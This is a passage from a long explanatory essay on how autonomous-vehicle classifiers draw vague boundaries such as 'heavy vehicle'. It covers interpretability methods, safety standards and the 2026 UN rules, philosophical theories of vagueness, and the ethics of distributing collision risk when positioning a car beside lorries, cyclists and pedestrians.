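- If a van has a logo on each door, covering one may change nothing, because the other is enough. The map then shows that neither matters.
- Different methods can produce different maps for the same image and model.
- Some popular methods produce almost the same map after an engineer replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Such a map mostly traces the edges in the picture and reveals little about what the network learned.

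Even a good saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced the classifier, not why. A bright patch on the side of a van might be due to the van's length, its lack of windows or the lettering on it.

A concept probe tests whether a network's internal numbers contain information about a named feature, such as a gap behind a vehicle's cab. Engineers collect examples of vehicles with and without the gap, then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from those numbers. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the numbers contain information about the gap.

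They may contain that information without affecting the label. If the probe uses the list of features *h* from the last layer, engineers can check for an effect directly. The probe gives a direction *v* in which the features change when a gap is present. Moving a small distance ε in that direction changes the difference between the truck and car logits by

ε × (w_truck − w_car) · v

If this value is close to zero, the feature has almost no direct effect on the boundary. If it is large and positive, moving in that direction makes "truck" more likely. But vehicles with a gap behind the cab also tend to be long and tall, so the probe may have found a direction for size instead. To separate these features, engineers need examples such as short vehicles with a gap and long vehicles without one.

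These methods are most useful for choosing what to test next. If a map suggests that a logo affects the label, the engineer can render the same van with and without the logo and compare the labels. This comparison provides much stronger evidence than the map.

### What the safety standards cover

Three industry standards are relevant to a misclassified van. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case, which is the structured argument and evidence that an automated vehicle is safe.

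*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that ISO 21448 doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks, and that ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning risks the most comprehensively of the standards it compares. UL 4600 identifies some problems specific to neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. The paper concludes that the standards still don't fully cover the weaknesses of deep neural networks.

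ISO/PAS 8800 offers the clearest place to record a class definition. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what developers should use to derive safety requirements under the standard, including the system's functions, safety analyses, weaknesses discovered in operation, and "input space definitions", which describe the inputs the system has to handle. A team could reasonably use the input space definitions to specify which vans, trailers and buses its classifier must recognise, and at what distances.

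*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* explains that the standard also organises work on datasets as a V-model. Developers move down one side of the V from requirements to finished work, then up the other, checking each stage against the matching requirement. The definition and label audits fit this structure well because each compares a result with the stage before it.

However, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as maximum error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that no one has done this for level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask a human to take over. For the two vans, the missing step would be to work out how many additional injuries to expect if the classifier labels 5% of heavy vans as light. Without that figure, a team can't tell whether the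 classifier's measured error rate is low enough.

### The UN rules and what outsiders can inspect

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. They must also have an audited safety management system, and monitor and report on their vehicles after sale. Test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. A manufacturer that used a graded series as evidence would presumably have to show that its simulated vans were realistic enough.

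These duties concern processes and evidence. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the draft rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits vague classes in one respect, because a fixed test with ten vans would encourage companies to get only those ten right. But it also relies heavily on the assessor, who has to notice if, for example, a safety case omits trailers. Draft guidance on interpreting the rules and suitable evidence was still under discussion this year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

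The law firm Bennett Jones notes in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that a system also must not rely on learning that modifies it while it drives. This makes audits more useful, because the boundary an assessor examines should stay the same until the manufacturer issues an update. After an update, engineers would need to repeat at least the model audit, since retraining on better bus data can also move the boundary for vans.

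The forum put the same rules into two international agreements. Under one, countries accept each other's approvals, so a classifier that one authority has examined can be sold in the other countries without further checks. The other agreement, which covers the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, although WAM reported that they would do so about a month after adoption.

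Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. Authorities can examine this data, but researchers and the public won't necessarily have access to it. Outsiders had a chance to influence the draft rules when the US regulator published its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but commenting on a rule doesn't let them inspect a company's labels.

Outsiders can do only some of this work without a company's cooperation. They can audit the definitions and labels of a public dataset that is published with its labeling instructions, and they can run a graded series on an open-source detector. For a commercial robotaxi, they can watch how it behaves near real vans and read the company's recall reports. But if the car leaves too little room beside a van, they can't tell whether the definition, the labels, the classifier or the planner caused it.

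An authority investigating such a case would need the class scores and thresholds from that moment, the labelling instructions and the model version. US investigators could reconstruct the changes of class in the Tempe crash because the test car had recorded them. A recorder that stored only speed, steering and braking would show that a car passed too close to a van, but not whether the software had classified the van as heavy.

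## Is there a correct boundary to find?

An audit can show that a classifier follows its definition of "heavy vehicle", but not that the definition matches the ordinary meaning of "heavy". Philosophers disagree about whether the ordinary meaning has an exact boundary. If it does, engineers could in principle look for it, but otherwise they have to choose a boundary and justify it in some other way.

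### A sharp line that nobody can know

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is ignorance of where those boundaries are. On this view, there is an exact rated mass at which vehicles become heavy, perhaps 3,742 kg, and each of the two vans either is heavy or isn't. This solves the sorites paradox without changing the rules of logic, because at one point in the series, ten more kilograms make a vehicle heavy.

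In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1995) asks epistemicists to show that such cut-offs exist and to explain why nobody can locate them. Timothy Williamson, a prominent epistemicist, argues that a word's meaning depends on how everybody uses it. On his view, if usage favours neither answer for some van, "heavy" doesn't apply to it. Every van is then either heavy or not, but this requires an exact point at which usage stops favouring "heavy", which seems as hard to believe in as the original boundary.

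Williamson explains the ignorance with a margin for error. Suppose the boundary is 3,742 kg and an engineer believes that a van rated at 3,745 kg is heavy. She is right, but if some people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary might have been 3,750 kg and she would have been wrong. Because she is right by luck, she doesn't know that the van is heavy. Her belief that a 40-tonne lorry is heavy doesn't depend on such luck.

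If epistemicism is right, there is a correct cut-off for "heavy", but designers have no way to check whether they have found it. A team could assign probabilities to different possible cut-offs and conclude that a 3.8-tonne van has, say, a 60% chance of being heavy. But it could never calibrate that figure, because nobody finds out afterwards whether the van counted as heavy.

### Several acceptable lines

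Supervaluationists hold that usage leaves the boundary of "heavy" open and allows several ways of making it precise. On their view, a statement is true if it is true under all of them. "The articulated bus is heavy" is therefore true. "The 3.5-tonne van is heavy" is true under some acceptable cut-offs and false under others, so they count it as neither true nor false.

Some statements about borderline vehicles are true wherever the line is drawn. If "heavy" refers to rated mass, for example, then a 3.8-tonne van is heavy if a 3.5-tonne van is. Designers can therefore require that raising only a vehicle's rated mass never changes its label from "heavy" to "not heavy". The classifier that changed the simulated van's label from "truck" back to "car" as the van grew longer failed a similar requirement for length.

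Supervaluationism also has the odd consequence that "There is an exact mass at which vehicles become heavy" counts as true, because it is true under every acceptable cut-off, even though no particular mass is the right one. Critics doubt that supervaluationists can mean this literally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Still, the claim describes an engineer's situation quite well, since the software needs some number and the way people use the word "heavy" doesn't determine which.

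Other philosophers think the boundary changes with context. Delia Graff Fara compared vague words to "weed", which applies to dandelions on a lawn but not on a dandelion farm. On this view, "heavy" would mean heavy enough to matter for the speaker's purpose, so a car could reasonably use one cut-off for overtaking and another for following.

The boundary can also depend on the order of the examples. The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that people who switch from "blue" to "green" partway through a series of colours would keep saying "green" on the way back, even for some colours they had just called blue. She and two psychologists confirmed this in an experiment. Annotators who sort vans from short to long may put the boundary in a different place from annotators who start with the longest. Shuffling the vans would prevent a consistent bias, but it wouldn't show which order gave the correct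 boundary.

### Degrees of heaviness and class scores

Degree theories replace true and false with a scale from 0 to 1, so "this van is heavy" might be true to degree 0.5. Class scores use the same scale but follow different rules. In the usual degree theory, an "and" statement has the lower of its two parts' values, and an "or" statement has the higher. The table assumes that "heavy" and "long" each have a value of 0.5 for some van, and that the two probabilities are independent.

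| Statement | Probability | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|
| The van is heavy and long | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The van is heavy or long | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The van is heavy and not heavy | 0 | 0.5 |

Software that adds up the scores in a class hierarchy treats them as probabilities. Scores of 0.48 for car, 0.45 for truck and 0.05 for bus then give a probability of 0.98 for "car, truck or bus". If the scores were degrees of truth, standard fuzzy logic would take the highest of them, so "car, truck or bus" would be true only to degree 0.48, but that would not be a good reason to doubt that a vehicle was there.

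Softmax scores also depend on which other classes the classifier has. The van that scored 0.245 as a truck would score only 0.087 if engineers added a "van" class and that class got a logit of 3, even though the vehicle is no less like a truck. Fog can also change the score without changing the van's weight.

A team could get closer to degrees by asking people how well "heavy" fits each van and training a model to predict their ratings. This would suit a side margin, which can grow gradually with the rating. But the philosopher Mark Sainsbury objects that degree theories replace one artificially sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between vans that are heavy to degree 0.62 and those that are heavier. A car also still needs a cut-off to choose between overtaking and waiting.

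### Could usage data reveal the line?

Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, argue that machine learning could find boundaries that epistemicists call unknowable. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Epistemicists say that vague words have sharp boundaries that humans cannot know. Kerr and Scharp take "cannot" to mean that it is beyond our technology.
2. These boundaries depend on how people use the words.
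3. Companies now collect vast amounts of data about what people say and do, and machine learning can find patterns in it.
4. Humans could therefore learn where some of the boundaries are, at least more precisely than before.
5. People will accept a machine's account of what their words mean only if it can explain its answers in terms they understand.

If step 4 is right, either vagueness is coming to an end or epistemicism is false. Kerr and Scharp prefer the second conclusion. They propose "technological epistemicism", the view that vagueness is ignorance that better technology can reduce and may eventually eliminate, though they don't claim to know it is true.

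One objection is that if people can learn the words' boundaries, the words were never vague. Kerr and Scharp reply that what is technologically possible changes over time. For example, Leibniz couldn't have used Microsoft Word. A word can likewise become less vague from one century to the next.

They also answer four reasons Williamson gives for thinking the boundaries unknowable:

- Nobody can survey every use of a word. Kerr and Scharp reply that only certain patterns matter, and companies can now collect enough data on them.
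- Slightly different usage would have moved the boundary. They reply that linguists base meanings on central patterns, especially judgements about which sentences imply or contradict each other, and a few different verdicts on borderline cases wouldn't change these.
- Nobody knows how usage determines meaning. They reply that linguists' theories of meaning already describe this, though imperfectly.
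- Usage includes mistakes. They reply that someone who mistakes a window for a door still accepts the same implications as everyone else.

These replies work better for meaning in general than for the exact position of a boundary. Speakers agree that a heavy vehicle isn't light, and that anything with a higher rated mass than a heavy vehicle is also heavy. Both judgements fit a cut-off at 3.5 tonnes as well as one at 3.8. Kerr and Scharp consider a similar objection and reply that linguistic theories do assign definite sets of objects to words. But a theory can imply that "heavy" has a definite set without specifying which vans are in it. Finding that out requires judgements about particular vans, and Williamson's points about mistakes and small differences apply again to those judgements.

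To show that the technology is possible, Kerr and Scharp imagine an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary". Someone points a phone at a wall and asks whether it is mauve, and the app answers that it is lavender. The app takes account of the lighting and the conversation, since both can affect what a colour word covers. Kerr and Scharp acknowledge that no such app existed, but argue that epistemicists would have to show it could never be built. A general model like the one used for *AnchorReasoning* can already answer this kind of question about a photograph of a van, but that doesn't show whether its answer follows from the word's meaning or from patterns in its training data.

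Their real-world example is plant identification. Suppose experts know a plant's genetics and biochemistry but can't tell whether it counts as an orchid. If a classifier trained on experts' earlier labels identifies it as one, Kerr and Scharp conclude that "orchid" has become less vague. They add that a botanist who had labelled an orchid as something else would have been mistaken, because the standard comes from botany as a whole. "Heavy vehicle" has no comparable scientific standard, so an annotator who calls a 3.5-tonne van heavy can't be shown to be wrong in the same way.

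Kerr and Scharp don't expect data to settle every borderline case. They find it most plausible, though they don't argue for it, that some cases come from ignorance of usage, some from gaps in usage, and some from indeterminacy in the world. Data could settle only the first kind. If usage has never determined whether the 3.5-tonne van is heavy, a larger dataset will measure the gap in usage more precisely but won't settle whether the van is heavy.

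Baumgaertner's *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals* describes another difficulty. Even if every category had a sharp boundary, testing cases to find it could move it. In his example, a system stores the ages 40, 47 and 50 as instances of "middle-aged" and accepts any age up to five years outside their range, so from 35 to 55. When it classifies a 53-year-old as middle-aged, it stores that age too, and the upper limit moves to 58. Baumgaertner proves that the more flexible such a category is, the less precisely anyone can locate its boundary, and argues that people plausibly work in a similar way. If they do, data on how they use a category would record its boundary at many different positions.

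In the fifth step of their argument, Kerr and Scharp imagine an "Explain Answer" button that runs SHAP, a method that uses game theory to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. For a van, it might show that length and a high roof contributed most to the answer "heavy". That explains why the classifier gave this answer, but not why long vans with high roofs ought to count as heavy. Such an explanation could therefore make people trust a boundary without giving them a good reason to.

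### What usage would tell a car about the two vans

Suppose seven in ten annotators call this type of van a truck, and a classifier has learned the annotators' habits perfectly. The table compares that result with other information a designer might want.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Van, 3.5 t | Van, 3.8 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do annotators call it a truck? | Appearance | 7 in 10 do | 7 in 10 do |
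| Is it heavy-duty for EU road charges? | Rated mass | No | Yes |
| How quickly can it stop? | Brakes, tyres, load and road | Unknown | Unknown |

Whichever label most annotators choose for the vans, it will be wrong for one of them on road charges, and it is little help in judging braking. The annotators can still be using the word correctly, because they are answering a different question from how a vehicle is charged or how it brakes.

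A survey could distinguish the vans by telling people their rated masses. If 40% then called the 3.5-tonne van heavy and 46% called the 3.8-tonne van heavy, the team would know a lot about how people use the word but would still have no boundary. It could choose the mass at which half the respondents say "heavy", but Williamson explicitly denies that the truth changes at the point where majority opinion does. The halfway point would be another convention, with no particular connection to stopping distance.

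### When people disagree about what a system should do

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply theories of vagueness to disputes about whether an AI system is safe. They connect three views of vagueness with three ways of getting feedback from people.

One version of epistemicism holds that a correct boundary exists, that people don't know where it is, and that more information may reveal it. Dobbe and colleagues link this view to preference learning, in which software infers what people want from their behaviour. For example, a team could record how much room drivers leave beside vans of different sizes. This version is closer to Kerr and Scharp's than to Williamson's, because Williamson doubts that more information would help.

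Others hold that the world gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing it over another. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with the belief that human values are too varied for any single scheme. They also associate it with refusal, meaning that people may reject a system's specification altogether. For example, a cyclists' organisation might refuse any class that lets a car pass closer to some road users than to others.

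On the remaining view, communities settle meanings by agreement, so two communities can draw different lines without either being wrong. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view to measuring whether outcomes are equitable. For example, a team might check whether its definition of "heavy" leads to more close passes in districts where many people drive small delivery vans.

These views fit together, but they don't logically imply each other. An engineer can believe that "heavy" has a sharp boundary and still think that cyclists should be able to reject the system. Dobbe and colleagues also use "vagueness" more broadly than most philosophers do, to include conflicts between values. Drivers who are unsure whether a 3.5-tonne van is heavy may have no such conflict.

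Their main claim, that mathematics alone can't settle a vague specification, is more persuasive. The formula for a decision threshold, for example, can't determine how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. They argue that a formal model always leaves something out, may not cover the values of other communities, and fixes too early both what the system should do and how people decide that. They want developers to give affected people ways to object throughout development, and to keep open the option of not building the system.

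In an earlier version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) describe a dispute over a confidence threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition service to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the organisation had used a lower threshold than the company recommended for such a serious task. A higher threshold would have reduced the false matches, but no threshold could settle the two sides' disagreement about whether police should use the system at all.

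### A line justified by its purpose

The best reply to these doubts is that a designer doesn't need the true boundary of "heavy", because a designer can justify a chosen line by its purpose. The philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson similarly argues that in a borderline case, a judge is no better than anyone else at answering "Is this drunk driving?", but someone who knows what the legislators intended may be better at answering "Should this be counted as drunk driving?"

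Suppose a class exists only to make a car leave extra room, and a team compares two cut-offs in 10,000 simulated passes. These figures are invented:

| Cut-off | Passes with too little room | Passes with unnecessary extra room |
|---|---|---|
| 6 metres | 2 | 300 |
| 7 metres | 6 | 100 |

Moving the cut-off from 7 to 6 metres prevents four close passes and adds 200 unnecessarily wide ones. The change is worthwhile if one close pass is worse than 50 wide ones. The team can measure how many passes of each kind a cut-off produces, but it has to decide how bad each kind is. Once it has done both, one of the two cut-offs is better for this purpose, even though neither is closer to the meaning of "heavy".

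This reply is strong because it requires no theory of vagueness. An epistemicist and a supervaluationist could accept the same cut-off while disagreeing about whether the van is in fact heavy. The reply also supports having several classes if the car has several purposes, and giving them plain names such as "needs extra room" so that nobody mistakes them for the ordinary category.

It doesn't fully answer Dobbe and colleagues, because people can disagree about the purpose or the costs. A delivery company may care more about delays, and a cyclist more about close passes. But they would be arguing about consequences they can examine, which seems more productive than arguing about whether a van is heavy.

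### One reading that silently replaces several

People can challenge a stipulated line only if they know that someone stipulated it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a language model selects one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the process by which people would normally discuss and justify the choice. One of their examples is an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". A judge asked a language model, which answered yes without setting out the competing interpretations.

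If a team used a model to label every "heavy vehicle" in its recordings, the model might go by size, while the team meant rated mass and the lawyers assumed the legal category. If the output is only a list of labels, nobody sees that the category could have been defined differently. The labels could then become the ground truth for later classifiers. If many companies used the same model, their datasets might no longer differ on pickups and vans, and engineers would lose a useful warning that the boundary is doubtful.

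The Ultimate Dictionary would carry this risk too. If people followed its answers, later usage data would partly reflect the app's earlier answers. Its boundary might then look increasingly well supported, even if it was arbitrary at first.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't object every time a model chooses a single meaning, since models often have to do so to be useful. Their paper is conceptual and concerns language models, so it doesn't estimate how often vehicle labels go wrong in this way.

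One proposed remedy comes from content moderation. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and cases with inconsistent verdicts go back to the people who wrote the policy. A vehicle-labelling team could test its definition of "heavy" in the same way and return any van whose label changes with the wording to the definition's writers. Consistent labels would be weaker evidence about the definition, however, because a model may apply the same unstated size criterion under every paraphrase.

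## Can moral and practical judgements be tied to these classes?

Once a team has defined a class such as "truck", it still has to decide how the car should treat vehicles in that class differently from others. Many drivers leave more room beside a truck without thinking about it. An engineer could copy this habit by adding 20 centimetres to the side margin whenever the classifier returns "truck".

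However, a car that moves 20 centimetres away from a lorry on its left moves 20 centimetres closer to whoever is on its right, perhaps a small car or a person pushing a bicycle along the verge. Human drivers do this now and then, but a fleet does it every time, so over millions of journeys some collisions that would have involved lorries will involve small cars or pedestrians instead. None of the people affected agreed to this. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that software that sets distances in ordinary traffic distributes risk among road users, whether or not its designers intended this.

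The table shows the trade-off with invented figures. A car halfway between a lorry and a small car hits each of them 10 times in a billion passes. Every 10 centimetres the car moves towards one vehicle multiplies the risk of hitting it by 1.65 and divides the risk of hitting the other by 1.65. A collision with the small car counts as 1 unit of harm, and a collision with the lorry counts as 2.

| Shift away from the lorry | Collisions with the lorry | Collisions with the small car | All collisions | Total harm |
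|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 7 cm | 7.0 | 14.2 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| 20 cm | 3.7 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 34.5 |

Under these assumptions, the shift with the lowest total harm is

x = ln(h_lorry / h_car) / (2k)

where the two *h* values are the harms and *k* is 5 per metre, which gives the factor of 1.65. The result is 7 centimetres. This shift slightly increases the number of collisions and raises the small car's risk by 42%. A shift of 20 centimetres does more harm in total than staying in the middle. Real risk curves will differ, but a team that copies the human habit without measuring them can't know whether it is helping.

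### How much does mass matter in a crash?

Mass is one reason to treat a collision with a lorry as worse. Suppose a car of mass *m*₁ meets a vehicle of mass *m*₂ head-on, and the two stay together after the impact. Their total momentum stays the same, so the car's speed changes by

Δv = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

The larger the change in the car's velocity, the more violently the collision throws its occupants around. The table assumes a 1.8-tonne car and a closing speed of 50 km/h, which is the speed at which the two vehicles approach each other. All vehicles except the empty van, the hatchback and the similar car are loaded to their rated mass, and the trailer pushes the pickup straight from behind.

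| Other vehicle | Mass | Change in the car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchback | 1.0 t | 17.9 km/h |
| Similar car | 1.8 t | 25.0 km/h |
| Van rated at 3.8 t, empty | 2.2 t | 27.5 km/h |
| Van rated at 3.5 t | 3.5 t | 33.0 km/h |
| Van rated at 3.8 t | 3.8 t | 33.9 km/h |
| Pickup and trailer | 6.2 t | 38.8 km/h |
| Lorry | 12 t | 43.5 km/h |
| Articulated bus | 28 t | 47.0 km/h |

The two loaded vans differ by 0.9 km/h, so the harm is almost the same, but a rule that adds 20 centimetres of room for vehicles above 3.5 tonnes would apply to only one of them. The rule would also give the empty 3.8-tonne van more room than the full 3.5-tonne one, although the empty van is less dangerous to the car.

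Harm does not jump at any particular mass. It rises fastest among the lightest vehicles, where going from a hatchback to a 1.8-tonne car adds 7.1 km/h to the speed change, yet most datasets put both in one class. If harm grows with the square of the speed change, the formula for the best shift gives the 3.8-tonne van about half a centimetre more room than the 3.5-tonne van, and the 12-tonne lorry about 5.5 centimetres more. Braking has a larger effect than either difference in mass. Reducing the closing speed by 1.3 km/h cancels the difference between the loaded vans, and a car braking at 7 m/s² does that in about a twentieth of a second.

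This model leaves out glancing blows, crumple zones and the height of a lorry's front, any of which could matter more than mass. It also considers only the people inside the car. A person pushing a bicycle has no crumple zone or seat belt, and a 1.8-tonne car that hits her at 50 km/h changes her speed by nearly 50 km/h. If she is on the verge and the lorry is on the other side, minimising harm may mean moving the car towards the lorry.

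### Three ways to choose a manoeuvre

Rules tied to a class are the easiest to write and test. An auditor can read "add 20 centimetres for trucks" and check whether the car does it. Such rules suit duties that depend on a vehicle's type, such as stopping for a school bus. They work poorly for harms that vary gradually, because the required behaviour changes abruptly at the class boundary and the rules usually cover only one side of the car.

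Expected-harm planning replaces the class with continuous estimates. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets out the standard version. The software lists the possible situations, such as "the pedestrian steps out" and "the pedestrian stays". It gives each situation *i* a probability *p_i* and gives the outcome of each action *a* a value *u*. It then chooses the action with the highest

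Σ_i p_i × u(a, i)

This method always produces a recommendation, even when every option is bad. It also avoids the abrupt change at a class boundary. If the car stores the numbers, investigators can see why the car moved.

But the method needs a value for every outcome, and simple values can be unfair. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, software that minimises injury would hit the one with the helmet, penalising her for being careful. Adding up harm also ignores who bears it. In the lorry example, the best total came from raising the small car's risk by 42%. A team could cap the increase in risk for any road user, though it would have to choose and defend that cap too. With a cap of 10%, the autonomous car could move only about 2 centimetres, so the cap would matter much more than the estimate of the lorry's mass.

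The third design takes the car's duties from traffic law. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford mechanical engineer who developed this approach with Ford, explains it in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). The car follows the traffic code unless it must break a rule to avoid a collision. If a cyclist suddenly enters its lane, the car may cross a double yellow line when nothing is coming the other way, but it may not swerve into an oncoming car whose driver has done nothing wrong. Gerdes's principle is that the car should do everything physically possible to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else.

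This design requires no estimate of how many people would die in each vehicle, and it gives law-abiding drivers a clear assurance. It also requires few classes, since traffic codes rarely give other drivers duties that depend on a vehicle's mass. But it gives little guidance when a lorry and a small car are both driving lawfully, because nobody has created a conflict and a car can move 7 centimetres within its lane without breaking any rule. Gerdes also mentions collisions caused by mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes, for which no other road user is responsible. The principle of dealing with whoever caused the conflict does not settle those cases, although the duty not to endanger others still applies.

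The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping systems combines duties with a comparison of risks. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a car may swerve to avoid an imminent collision only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking, for the car's occupants and for other road users.
- It doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

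The last two conditions protect people outside the original conflict, much as Gerdes wants. The first still requires an estimate of harm, which could depend on the mass of a nearby lorry. A designer who follows the law therefore can't avoid such estimates entirely.

### What people say they want

If someone has to choose values, a team might ask the public. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people to choose whom a self-driving car should save when somebody had to die. Hölzer reports that it collected 40 million responses in ten languages from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. People tended to save larger groups and younger people, among other preferences.

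Participants had to favour one side. Hölzer describes a much smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, with fewer than 1,000 participants, which added the option of treating both sides equally. With this option, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% chose to treat people equally regardless of age. But 53.1% still preferred to save people who were obeying the rules.

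The result for group size is in dispute. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book Hölzer reviews, report that 81.6% still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the two figures. If he is right, the preference they consider the most widely shared loses its majority when people can decline to choose. Anyone citing the study for either view would first have to settle this.

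Krügel and Uhl asked about risk in ordinary traffic instead of certain death. Their representative German sample had 4,104 people, of whom 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and took part. Each participant saw one of 29 traffic situations, with a self-driving car between two other road users, and could move the self-driving car sideways in 99 steps. The researchers varied the number of people in the other vehicles, whether one road user was a cyclist, and whether participants had to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. They told participants that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that the middle position made a collision least likely.

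On average, participants moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people, accepting a higher overall chance of a crash to protect the larger group. When the self-driving car was empty, each unit increase in the passenger ratio moved it an estimated 2.3 steps, so having five people on one side and one on the other moved it about nine steps further than having one on each side. Participants who imagined themselves in the car chose about the same positions, even though this increased their own risk. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not statistically significant with one person on each side (p = 0.088).

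These average shifts don't show that most people want the car to move. If 18% of participants had pushed it to the edge and everyone else had left it in the middle, treating both sides equally, the average would also have moved about nine steps. The averages therefore don't necessarily contradict Hölzer's reading of the other study.

Another weakness is that the study excluded more than half its sample. This ensured that the remaining participants understood the task, but they may no longer represent the German population. None of the situations included a lorry, so the study provides no evidence on whether people want more room beside heavy vehicles when this endangers someone else.

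### When the car cannot tell who is there

Participants in these surveys know exactly who is in danger, but a car has to infer it. According to Hölzer, current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and they can't always count the people involved. This makes even a simple rule like "protect the larger group" hard to follow.

Suppose three people are standing on the left and two on the right, some partly hidden, and the software detects each person with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. The probabilities work out as follows:

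| What the software counts | Probability |
|---|---|
| More people on the left (correct) | 58% |
| The same number on both sides | 30% |
| More people on the right | 12% |

A survey might show overwhelming support for saving the larger group, but this car would correctly identify that group only slightly more than half the time. If it treated its count as certain, it would sometimes steer towards the larger group while appearing to follow the public's wishes.

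A planner may also have to guess how many people are in a vehicle, because they are often not visible. It could use the class "bus" as a proxy for many passengers and keep further away from buses. But the articulated bus would have the same label whether it was carrying 80 people or returning empty to its depot. If it had no passengers, the planner would move risk onto a cyclist to protect only the driver.

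Changing labels cause further trouble if the software ranks classes by priority. If the planner in the Tempe crash had protected pedestrians and cyclists first, people in vehicles second and unknown objects last, Elaine Herzberg's priority would have risen and fallen several times as the software switched her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

Expected-harm planning is less sensitive to small changes in the scores. If an object scores 0.70 as a 1.5-tonne car and 0.30 as a 12-tonne lorry, the expected speed change in the head-on collision is 29 km/h. If the lorry score rises to 0.35, the expected change rises only to 30 km/h, so the manoeuvre need hardly change. The method works only if the scores are calibrated, and it doesn't help when the software has failed to detect a person.

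### Do crash dilemmas help designers?

Philosophers use the term "trolley problems" for cases like those in the Moral Machine, after a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Many engineers consider these cases irrelevant because real cars almost never face a choice between two certain outcomes. Keeling replies that the ideal gas law helps explain how real gases behave, although no real gas is ideal. Similarly, a simplified dilemma can show which features of an action matter morally.

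In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. The automated car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the others. Keeling thinks the car is morally permitted to brake, although this leads to more deaths. If so, harm can't be the only thing that matters, and software that only minimises harm has the wrong objective.

He also answers the objection that dilemmas leave out risk. Uncertainty affects the probabilities *p* in the expected-value formula, while dilemmas help determine the values *u*. A designer needs both, because it makes no sense to calculate expected value without first deciding what has value.

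In *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Heather Roff (2018) argues that trolley dilemmas distract people from more important choices. She expects automated cars to use partially observed Markov decision processes, in which software with incomplete knowledge makes a long series of decisions, each chosen for its expected future reward. There is no single moment at which it chooses between one death and five. Training it on such a case would take hundreds or thousands of repetitions, and engineers would already have to know which choice to reward. Roff would rather examine the objectives engineers choose, how the software trades one against another, and who benefits. For example, automated deliveries might serve wealthy districts and neglect poorer ones that have few food shops.

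Roff is right that a dilemma can't supply a control policy, but this doesn't answer Keeling, who uses dilemmas to test objectives. The case of the two motorcyclists shows that such a test can work, because it exposes a fault in minimising injury even though a car is unlikely to meet anything like it. Roff's technical argument also applies to some systems more than others. For example, Autoware's side margins are explicit settings, so anyone can question them without modelling how a car learns.

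Gerdes rejects calculations that trade one person's life for others'. He argues that no car can predict how everyone will react or what an impact will do, and that manufacturers could face liability for trying. This objection is strong against steering into one person to save five, but weaker against small shifts within a lane. A manufacturer can measure the effects of those shifts over many journeys, even though it can't predict any single collision.

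Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz but wrote his review as a doctoral student, wants braking to be the default in crash situations. Swerving adds uncertainties, such as a vehicle the sensors have missed or a loose surface off the road where the car might roll over. His conclusion fits the collision calculation, where very brief braking mattered more than the difference between the vans. But hard braking can also injure people, as it did in the Zoox collisions. A braking default also doesn't help in the far more common situation where no crash is imminent and the car has to choose a position in its lane.

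### German rules on distinguishing between people

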